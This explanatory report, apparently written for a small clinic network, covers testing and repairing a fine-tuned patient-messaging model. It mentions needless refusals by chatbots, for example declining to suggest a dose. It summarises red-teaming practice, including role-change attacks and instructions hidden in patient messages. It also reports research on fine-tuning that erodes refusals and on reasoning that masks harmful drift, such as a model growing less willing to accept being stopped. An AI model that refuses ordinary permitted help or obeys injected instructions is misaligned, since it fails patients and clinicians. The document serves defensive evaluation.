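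The safety text may not be the only reason. In the legal and financial runs, replay used more than four times as much domain data as ordinary fine-tuning. The healthcare runs used equal amounts, so the extra data can't explain Gemma's 45-point rise. But replay also had more examples and processed them in smaller batches, which works out at about 2,500 weight updates instead of 900. Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches tend to weaken safety further. The models in the other experiments were also several times larger. The text is still the most likely main cause, but confirming this would require repeating Paramkusham's runs with refusals as the safety text.

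Adding refusals can make a model less accurate. In Peng and colleagues' test, SafeInstr lowered accuracy on the medical questions from 94% to 70% in Llama-2-7B and from 95% to 74% in Llama-3-8B. However, they were comparing it with their own method, and researchers usually tune competing methods less carefully. Their own method kept accuracy at about 95% and harmful answers below 9% in both models, but it needs an extra network trained on about 100 million tokens, mostly from harmful prompts, which is more than the clinics' engineer could manage.

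A cheaper experiment would be to give the starting model a few hundred harmful requests, keep its refusals and mix them into the clinics' data. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on its own answers changes it least. The engineer should compare drafts from models trained with and without these refusals, in case the refusals make the model too cautious with ordinary patients.

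### Repairing a model after training

Some methods change the weights of a finished model without further training. Hsu and colleagues' SafeLoRA, published in 2024, is one of the simplest. It needs the fine-tuned add-on and two versions of the starting model, one from before safety training and one from after it. For each layer with an add-on, the software follows these steps:

1. It subtracts the pretrained weights from the safety-trained ones: V = W_safe − W_pretrained. The result shows how the developer's later training, including safety training, moved the layer.
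2. It builds a projection from that movement: C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is its overall size. Multiplying by C mainly keeps changes in the directions where V is large.
3. It applies the projection to the LoRA update, ΔW = BA, to get CΔW.
4. It measures how closely ΔW and CΔW point in the same direction. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer as it is.

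Suppose safety training moved a layer one unit along the first of two directions and not at all along the second. Projecting a fine-tuning update of (0.3, 0.4) onto the first direction gives (0.3, 0). The similarity between the two is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.7, the method would replace the update with its projection. The layer would then lose whatever it had learned in the second direction, which can reduce accuracy. The method also assumes that safety and useful skills occupy different directions in the weights, which researchers dispute.

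#### The SafeTune library

SafeLoRA is one of many methods in SafeTune, a software library that Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. With a few lines of code, an engineer can use SafeTune to test a fine-tuned model, repair it and retest it. In a medical example close to the clinics' situation, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations, then tried three patches. The two refusal columns come from different sets of harmful requests.

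| Model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Repaired with Task Arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| Repaired with RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| Repaired with SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

The loss of refusals was much larger than in Paramkusham's healthcare runs. Paramkusham trained on exam and research questions, many with very short answers, so the conversations are probably a better guide to how the clinics' archive would affect a model. SafeMERGE, which moves only selected layers back towards a safety-trained model, recovered about half the loss on HarmBench in 4.3 seconds without lowering the exam score. This example doesn't include SafeLoRA.

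A careless repair can leave a model worse off than no repair. Task Arithmetic adds a safety-related change to the weights, and the version in the table applied that change at 20% of full strength. In another run at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. These patches also need a compatible safety-trained reference model, which the engineer may have to find or train. SafeTune's licence allows free use for research and audits but bars commercial use, so a startup would need a separate licence to sell a model it had repaired with the library.

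#### Patches published in November 2026

Seth and colleagues' medical results don't show how many harmless requests the repaired models refused. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured such refusals with 1,000 everyday instructions. SafeMERGE raised false refusals by 14.4 points in a medical version of Llama-2-7B and by 11.2 points in one of Gemma-2-9B. The paper's own patch, SPECTRA, raised them by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

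To apply SPECTRA, the engineer records the starting model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a refusal direction, *r*. The software then finds the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts in the fine-tuned model, written as a projection Π, and changes the layer's weights:

W_new = W + α r rᵀΠW

Here α sets the strength of the push towards refusal. A request that strongly activates the harmful part gets a large push, and an ordinary request should get almost none. Unsafe answers to harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6% in the Llama model and from 20.0% to 5.4% in the Gemma model, and scores on two medical question sets didn't change. The engineer needs both models' weights, sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and enough skill to choose the layer and strength for each model. The everyday instructions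 weren't specifically medical, so the clinics should also check how the patched model responds to worried questions about overdoses.

A patch that someone else has prepared would demand less skill. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a small file, made once for each starting model, that engineers can attach to any fine-tuned version and later remove. Before patching, eight variants of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version. The patch added 8.5 points, with little change in false refusals or general ability. It also made models built from Qwen3-1.7B safer, but with worse effects on false refusals and general ability. The eight Llama variants include coding and cybersecurity models but no medical ones, so there is less evidence for using this patch in a clinic than for using SPECTRA.

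These patches are all meant to restore refusals. They don't teach the model to answer honest questions correctly, and they wouldn't bring back the advice about worsening symptoms that nearly disappeared from Seegmiller and colleagues' fine-tuned drafts. To restore that advice, the clinics would have to add it to the replies in their training data or ask for it in the prompt.

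## How many tests are needed and how far to trust the scoring

Suppose the engineer gives the finished model 300 past patient messages and the clinicians find nothing dangerous in its drafts. The true rate of dangerous drafts could still be above zero, because 300 messages are only a sample. If that rate is *p* and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time solves this equation:

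(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the clinics can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/300, or 1%. One dangerous draft among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. For the clinics, a 1% rate of dangerous drafts would mean about one a day if each of the twelve clinicians answers ten messages a day.

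The limit also applies only to messages like the ones tested. If 30 of the 300 come from patients on blood thinners, finding no failures in those 30 rules out only failure rates above about 10% for that group. The engineer should add messages on the subjects the clinicians fear most and report those results separately. Several messages from one patient about the same problem also provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

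### Giving both models the same prompts

It takes more tests to find out whether fine-tuning made the model less safe, because the engineer has to compare two uncertain rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of prompts. If each model gets its own separate set, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the unsafe response rates before and after fine-tuning. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts for each model.

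The engineer needs fewer prompts if both models get the same ones. Some requests draw unsafe answers from almost any model and others from none, so with separate sets one model could get more of the risky requests by chance. Suppose fine-tuning makes 3.5% of answers newly unsafe and 0.5% newly safe, which is again a 3-point rise in unsafe answers. Miller's formula for shared prompts then gives about 340 prompts, though the exact test described next needs slightly more.

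In this invented example, the engineer gives 300 malicious requests to both models. The starting model gives 6 unsafe answers and the fine-tuned model gives 18.

| | Unsafe after | Safe after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 4 | 2 |
| Safe before | 14 | 280 |

McNemar's test uses only the 16 requests where the result changed. If fine-tuning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 16 tosses is (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536, or 0.0021. Doubling this to allow for an equally large change in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.004. The estimated rise is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.6. A test that ignored the pairing would give a larger p-value of about 0.012, which is weaker evidence of a change.

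The engineer can do this with the free Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which runs on a laptop and uses the exact McNemar test when fewer than 25 results have changed. The library can also correct for multiple comparisons. If the engineer tested ten categories of request separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were significant at the 5% level when tested alone, but not after correction.

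A small p-value shows that these two models differ, but training again on the same data might not do the same damage, because results also vary with the random seed.

### Paraphrases and repeated answers

Writing 50 questions in six ways each produces 300 prompts, but these provide less evidence than 300 independent prompts because a model that answers one wording safely will probably answer the others safely too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wordings per question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, the divisor is 3, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. A test with no unsafe answers would then rule out only unsafe-answer rates above 3%. If all six wordings always gave the same result, the prompts would be equivalent to 50 independent ones,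 and the limit would be 6%.

Miller found that ignoring such groups can make results look far too precise. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Chandrahas's library handles groups by resampling. It draws 50 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all six wordings of each, and recalculates the difference between the models. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Resampling doesn't help when there are no failures, because every draw will have none either. The cautious choice then is to use the number of questions, not prompts, in the rule of three.

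Running the same prompt several times can be worthwhile because a model's answers vary. If a model answers a request unsafely one time in ten, one run has a 10% chance of revealing it and five runs have a 41% chance. Averaging over runs also makes comparisons between models more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if they answer different questions once each, but by only 2 to 4 points if they answer the same questions and their scores are averaged over many runs.

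Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, would make answers more consistent. Miller advises against doing this just for consistency, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. The clinics should test at the temperature they will use with patients.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats a safety test like a laboratory scale that must be checked against itself and against known weights. The study used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, the second of which can write out its reasoning before it answers. One set of questions tested whether a model declines resources or influence it doesn't need, and another whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sets had 30 questions in six wordings. A third set had 35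 harmful requests.

In what Kaplan calls a null test, every version of each model answered all the questions twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was due to chance. On the questions about self-interest, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. Its 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, which matches the expected error rate of 5%. A 3-point difference between two runs of the clinics' own model would also be unremarkable.

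For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, with between 1% and 100% of the correct answers replaced by subtly harmful ones. Kaplan compared them with a model fine-tuned on only the correct answers, so any difference came from the harmful content and not from fine-tuning itself.

These checks show how small a change the test can detect. With 30 questions on self-interest, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points in the Qwen model with reasoning on. In the Llama model, or in Qwen with reasoning off, the change would have to be about 6.5 to 11 points for the same chance of detection. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

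When the test found no change, Kaplan reported how large a change it could have missed. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired answer about self-interest 1.2 points less often after training on 75% harmful answers than after training on correct ones, and the 90% interval stayed within 3 points of zero. Llama's rate was 2.2 points lower after training on correct advice than before fine-tuning, but the interval reached 8.6 points. Only the first result is good evidence that little changed, though many papers would describe both as "no significant change".

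#### What reasoning hid

Qwen seemed little affected by a large amount of harmful training data until Kaplan switched off its reasoning. The table shows how many points its self-interest score fell and how often it gave harmful answers to 240 new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall in score, reasoning on | Fall in score, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
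|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The true rates of harmful medical advice are probably higher than measured, because the judge model flagged only 77% of answers already known to be harmful. The model's internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, so the training had changed the model even when its answers looked fine.

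A little reasoning hid most of the change. When 75% of the training data was harmful, about 250 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall from 21 points to 5. The model's written reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so it didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

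An engineer who wants faster drafts might well switch reasoning off after testing the model with it on. The clinics should test the setting they will use, and test again if they change it.

The results after training on only correct advice are closer to the clinics' situation. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after fine-tuning, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan calls these findings exploratory, and they are imprecise because the test used only 35 requests, but they agree with the other experiments that trained models on harmless data.

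The study has some weak points. Kaplan decided which answers counted as desirable and checked the judge's labels on only 20 replies, while an AI assistant checked 60. Some comparisons used models on different rented servers, and results for the same model varied by up to 3 points between servers. None of this could explain a 30-point gap. The engineer can avoid the server problem by running both models on the same machine.

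### When the judge or the benchmark changes the answer

Kaplan is only partly right that a judge model needn't be very good to detect a change, because its errors cancel out if it scores both versions the same way. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The false alarms cancel on average, but a real rise of 4 percentage points in unsafe answers would show up as only 3, because the judge misses some of the new failures. The comparison also depends on the judge's error rates being the same for both versions, and fine-tuning can change them.

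Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed how this happens. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each. They tested the models after every epoch on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. Two of the datasets taught the models to answer with a single letter or with "True" or "False", and some models answered the safety prompts the same way. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, one replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard 3 marked the reply as unsafe.

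Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard marked many meaningless one-character answers as unsafe, which can badly distort the results. Llama Guard rated the 8-billion-weight Qwen model's answers as harmful for 6.8% of the prompts before training on multiple-choice science questions and 35.8% afterwards. Much of such a rise may occur because the model has lost some of its ability to hold a conversation.

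The choice of judge also mattered when the answers were ordinary text. Between the first and fifth epochs of training the smallest Llama model on general instructions, its answers became less harmful according to Llama Guard but more compliant according to the SORRY-Bench judge. Both could be right, because a compliant answer isn't always harmful.

The choice of benchmark could also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts with clearly harmful intent. A firm that picked its benchmark after seeing the scores could report whichever result it preferred.

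The effects of the remedies are also uncertain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to Llama-3.1-8B after training it on science questions. The safest repaired version gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% before the repair, a difference of about six answers in 1,840. It was also 6 points less accurate. With the larger Qwen model, accuracy fell by 10 points and the rate of harmful answers rose slightly.

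They recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as it usually does with nonsense. The engineer could also read 20 answers before trusting any score. They suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format the model was trained to use. If the shop integrator's model answers only "theft" or "no theft", labelled video clips are a better test than written requests for dangerous advice, which reveal little about it.

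Studies also disagree about how much noise the judge adds. Kaplan's judge gave 98.5% of replies the same label when it scored them again, and contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in a comparison. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three judges to score 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences linked to the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated safety rate.

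Both findings can be true, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. One fixed judge may be enough to detect a change, but an absolute figure such as "2% unsafe" depends heavily on which judge produced it. Judges can disagree on patient questions too, as they did about overconfidence in Doshi's study. Messing estimates that using three judges, each with three versions of the scoring instructions, would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost.

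### Checking a judge against two clinicians

The clinics can check a judge by having two clinicians label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. In this invented example, each clinician marks 20 answers as unsafe.

| | Clinician B: unsafe | Clinician B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: unsafe | 15 | 5 |
| Clinician A: safe | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 answers, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each marked 20% as unsafe at random, both would say "unsafe" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "safe" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement goes beyond chance:

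κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that labelled every answer safe would agree with clinician A 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0. With only 100 answers, the clinicians' true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. If their kappa is low, they should clarify what counts as unsafe before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

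The clinicians then discuss the ten disagreements and settle on 20 unsafe answers and 80 safe ones. Suppose the judge flags 16 of the unsafe answers and 4 of the safe ones. Its kappa against the settled labels is 0.75, a little below the 0.81 reported for the SORRY-Bench judge. The two error rates are more useful to the engineer than kappa, because they show how to correct a result:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

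If this judge flags 18 of 300 new answers (6%), the estimate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%. Most of the flagged answers would be harmless.

The correction depends on the two error rates, which are uncertain because they come from a small sample. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that allows for this uncertainty. Suppose the clinics want 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. With the numbers above, the model passes only if the judge flags at most 12 of the 300 answers. But the judge would flag about 15 on average even if every answer were safe, so a perfectly safe model would fail roughly three times out of four. The test suits larger projects, and the paper illustrates it with 10,000 judged answers.

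A small team is better off having someone read every flagged answer, which removes the false alarms. The judge will still miss some unsafe answers. If it detects 80% of them, 300 answers with no confirmed failures give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 / (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. Since the 80% estimate is based on only 20 unsafe answers, the true detection rate could be as low as 56%, which would raise the limit to 1.8%.

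### A test plan for the clinics

The plan below assumes it takes two minutes to read a patient's message and a draft, and one minute to label an answer to a malicious request. The engineer runs the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same machine, with the settings the clinics will use.

| Part of the test | Prompts | Answers | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests, two runs per model | 300 | 1,200 | 5.3 |
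| Past messages from different patients, one run per model | 300 | 600 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary open questions, one run per model | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Settling disagreements | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 650 | 1,900 | about 31 |

Two clinicians label 100 answers to the malicious requests to check the judge, and one reads the other answers it flags, estimated at about 120. The two runs also serve as a null test. If the true rates matched the worked example, with 14 of 300 answers newly unsafe and 2 newly safe, even a single run would detect the rise in unsafe answers about 85% of the time.

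Clinicians review all 600 drafts addressed to patients without knowing which model wrote them, and mark any that could hurt someone. A second clinician rereads 100 of the drafts. The engineer checks the answers to the open questions for signs of emergent misalignment.

Each clinician would need to spend about two and a half hours. Their time would cost about $1,550 in total at the $50 an hour that Seegmiller and colleagues paid. A physician's time may be worth far more to the clinics, and at $150 an hour the total would be about $4,650. Eight hours on one graphics card should be ample for generating 1,900 short answers and running the judge, and would add $24 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The engineer will also need a few days to prepare the prompts and analyse the results. If the model can reason and the clinics might turn reasoning on or off, they should run the malicious requests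 with both settings.

The clinics should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results. They might require that the fine-tuned model produce no dangerous drafts and show no significant rise in unsafe answers to malicious requests. When they retrain the model, they can reuse the malicious requests and the starting model's answers, so the next test takes less work. But if the engineer keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same prompts, the score will overstate the model's safety, so the clinics should keep some prompts unused until the final check.

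To rule out a rate of dangerous drafts above 1 in 1,000, the clinics would need to read 3,000 drafts and find none dangerous, which would take about 100 hours. They are more likely to reach that number by checking samples of real drafts after launch.

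## Red-teaming with a small team

The clinics' test plan counts failures on prompts chosen in advance, so it can miss kinds of failure nobody anticipated. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail and follow up wherever it looks weak. A clinician who sees the model mishandle a message about a newborn can write five similar messages to find out whether the problem is newborns, fevers or doses.

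Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, explain why a fixed benchmark isn't enough. HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, penalises unsafe content only if clinicians listed it beforehand as an unsafe response to that question. They argue that HealthBench misses most of the ways to give bad medical advice because there are almost endless possibilities.

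Red-teaming can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use, though. Suppose the clinicians write 100 difficult messages and 20 of the drafts are dangerous. If one real message in 50 is that difficult and the model handles the rest safely, 0.4% of its everyday drafts would be dangerous, compared with 4% if one in five is that difficult. Red-teaming doesn't measure how common difficult messages are, so the clinics still need their sample of past messages. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) studied ordinary use instead, by randomly assigning 1,298 people to use either an AI model or another source of help with medical scenarios.

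### Clinicians who probed chatbots

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford-led event with 80 participants. Each table had at least one clinical and one computing expert. Participants wrote 376 prompts for tasks such as planning treatment and summarising notes. The organisers asked for realistic scenarios and for difficult prompts that would expose weaknesses. The team gave the prompts to three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later to GPT-4o. Two medical students reviewed each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

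The reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate. About half of these contained factual errors, and 101 showed bias. Only 71, or 4.7% of all answers, contained statements that could harm someone who followed them.

These models are long out of date, but it is still worth testing for the same failures. They often gave inappropriate answers when the user asked indirectly and assumed they would comply. They would answer that health information doesn't belong in a public place, then write a letter containing a diagnosis for someone to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace. In one summary, a model wrote that a patient had never been pregnant, although the notes listed a caesarean. The reviewers also counted needless refusals as failures, such as GPT-4's refusal to suggest an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman.

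Newer versions didn't always do better. At least one of the three later versions answered inappropriately on 81 (29%) of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately. Some of this may be chance, because three versions had three chances to give an inappropriate answer, but it is a good reason to retest after changing the starting model.

Draelos and colleagues also call their study red-teaming, but they used ordinary questions like those search engines suggest, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. They asked four public chatbots 222 of these questions in late 2024. Physicians then assessed the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

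| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The fourth chatbot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave problematic answers to 27.5% of the questions. Several chatbots recommended giving infants water, which can kill a young baby. Nobody wrote the questions to trick the chatbots, so these percentages are closer to a rate for ordinary use than the Stanford figures are. But patients may give a chatbot more context than they give a search engine. Only one physician judged each answer, so the study doesn't measure how often another physician would have disagreed.

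The most common problem was not asking for information that would change the advice. When a pregnant woman reports bleeding, for example, the right response depends on how far along she is. The clinics should test this carefully, because Seegmiller and colleagues' fine-tuned models hardly ever asked about symptoms.

All four chatbots failed on nine of the questions, but they mostly struggled with different ones. The clinics can therefore get test ideas from a published list of another model's failures, but the list can't replace probing their own model.

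A more recent study, *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, tested five chatbots on questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes. Of their 300 answers, 28 (9.3%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe. The rates ranged from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for Doubao, but each chatbot gave only 60 answers, so the gap is between three unsafe answers and nine, and the statistical test didn't detect a difference between the chatbots. The researchers also graded severity, which a count of unsafe answers alone would hide, and rated six of the 28 as major.

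#### Medical and open models in 2026

Chang and colleagues noted that few people outside the companies that make the models had done red-teaming in healthcare. The 2026 work on medical models is still mostly on a scale that no clinic could match. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers wrote about 10,000 adversarial queries in Chinese, including requests for unauthorised prescriptions, requests for treatments that break guidelines, and attempts to make the model adopt a different role. Separately, 160 physicians spent two months reviewing tasks for the project. The developers trained the model on these queries, so they don't provide an independent test, but a clinic can still borrow the categories.

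*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two best at diagnosis and at analysing medical records, but all seven were highly vulnerable when researchers tried to make them write disinformation. These were general models, so the result doesn't show how a clinic's fine-tuned version would behave.

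### What gets in the way

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work. Testing often started only after a product was built, sometimes just before release, when fixing a serious fault was expensive. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. When another team found that it could get into the core of a weather-prediction system, angry managers ordered the team to stop.

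Some organisations did only enough to satisfy regulators. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm, because regulators would go after the worst. The interviewees didn't say how much red-teaming cost, but they said it required staff and computing power and delayed launches. They also described the strain of reading violent or sexual material, usually without formal support from their employers.

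A small clinic has less hierarchy, but the engineer attacking the system may have spent months building it. One interviewee warned that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in predictable places. The clinicians should therefore write most of the prompts. The clinic's owners should also agree before the exercise that a serious failure will delay the launch.

Clinicians may also notice dangers that engineers don't. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), an account of a conference workshop, argues for including them for this reason. Yet Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Nineteen tested only single prompts, although some harmful behaviour appears only over several messages. Most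 of the 22 were academics, so company teams may work differently.

Many of these practitioners used judge models because they had too many answers to read. One had helped to run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. But they worried about judges that scored the same prompt differently on different occasions. One complained that people adopt a judge without checking that it suits the task. If the judge's definition of harm is wrong, every decision based on its scores may be wrong too, including which faults to fix. High-quality judges can also be expensive, and OpenAI banned one laboratory's account because its tests generated harmful content. The clinics can avoid most of these problems by keeping the exercise small, having people score the answers, and running the model on their own machine.

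### Tools that one engineer can run

In Ren and colleagues' study, 11 of 15 practitioners had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or poorly suited to their work. For the clinics, such tools are most useful for running prompts, saving the answers and trying well-known attacks, while clinicians look for medical failures.

Four free, open-source tools cover most of what a single engineer would need. The table describes them as they stood in 2025.

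| Tool and maker | What it does | Skill needed | Medical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, UK AI Security Institute | Runs any set of prompts and scores the answers with rules, people or a judge model | Some Python programming | Medical question sets in a companion collection |
| garak, NVIDIA | Scans a model for known weaknesses, such as leaking data or obeying hidden instructions | Command line | Very little |
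| PyRIT, Microsoft | Automates attacks, including conversations in which one model keeps rewriting its requests to another | Confident Python programming | Can load some medical safety datasets |
| Moonshot, AI Verify Foundation in Singapore | Runs benchmarks and lets people send the same prompt to several models from a web page | Some technical set-up, then a browser | Some medical exam questions |

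Inspect is probably the best starting point, because the engineer can load the clinicians' own prompts and run them again after each change. Moonshot may suit clinicians who want to type prompts themselves. A garak scan is worthwhile because the clinics' model reads text from outsiders, who could put instructions to the model in a patient message. PyRIT takes more effort and makes most sense if patients will talk to the model directly.

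The medical content in these tools cannot replace the clinicians' prompts. Exam questions mostly test knowledge. MedSafetyBench, one of the datasets that PyRIT can load, covers medical ethics and includes requests such as help with a fake medical licence, which few of the clinics' patients will ask for.

Software can also search for medical failures by changing its prompts as it goes. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test 15 models for robustness, privacy, bias and false statements. The software can try far more variations than a few clinicians could, but someone still has to check whether the reported failures are real.

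Open-source tools can lose their maintainers, and an old version may not work with a new model. Before choosing a tool, the engineer should check that it has had a release in the past few months and try it on the starting model.

### A two-day exercise for the clinics

Before the exercise, a clinician and the engineer go through the clinics' complaints, near misses and incident reports, and choose five harms to test. These records cover only past problems, so the two should also consider new errors the model could introduce.

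| Harm | Useful records | What the prompts should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Late call-backs, unexpected hospital admissions | Serious symptoms that the patient mentions only in passing |
| Unsafe advice about medicines | Prescribing errors, queries from pharmacists | Interactions, doses, pregnancy and kidney disease |
| Failure to ask a vital question | Complaints about unsuitable advice | Messages that leave out age, pregnancy or current medicines |
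| Breach of privacy | Letters and messages sent to the wrong person | Relatives, employers and others who ask about a patient |
| Misuse or manipulation | Fraudulent or threatening requests | False claims of authority, and instructions aimed at the model |

The exercise needs seven of the twelve clinicians, though not all at once. Four write prompts, two review the drafts, and the seventh settles disagreements. The engineer runs the model and records every prompt, answer and setting. All patients in the prompts are invented. Anyone can decline to work on distressing subjects such as suicide or child abuse.

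| When | Task | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Choose the harms | 3 |
| Day 1, morning | Write 120 prompts, 24 for each harm | 12 |
| Day 1, afternoon | Review drafts for 80 of the prompts | 6.3 |
| Day 2, morning | Fix the failures | 3 |
| Day 2, afternoon | Retest, including the 40 held-back prompts | 8.7 |
| Total | | 33 |

The clinicians' time would cost between $1,650 and $4,950 at the hourly rates used for the main test plan, assuming six minutes to write each prompt and two minutes to review each draft.

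On the first morning, each writer tries a few messages on the model and follows up on anything that looks weak. About a quarter of the prompts should be exchanges of two or three messages, because Liu and colleagues found that models' safety scores fell as conversations went on. The seventh clinician then randomly sets aside eight prompts for each harm and hides them from the engineer. Different wordings of the same scenario should go in the same set, or the held-back prompts will be too similar to the ones the engineer sees.

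In the afternoon, the two reviewers read the drafts separately. They mark each as safe or unsafe, grade the unsafe ones as minor, moderate or major, and note the words that caused the problem. They also mark refusals and evasive replies to patients who deserved an answer. The clinician who settles disagreements should write down the reason for each decision so the next exercise can use the same standard.

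On the second morning, the engineer and one of the clinicians sort the failures by cause and fix the major ones first. They might change the model's written instructions or give it a clinic leaflet to consult. For messages that mention chest pain, it may be safer to alert a clinician and produce no draft. Retraining won't fit into two days, and the clinics would have to repeat their main test plan afterwards.

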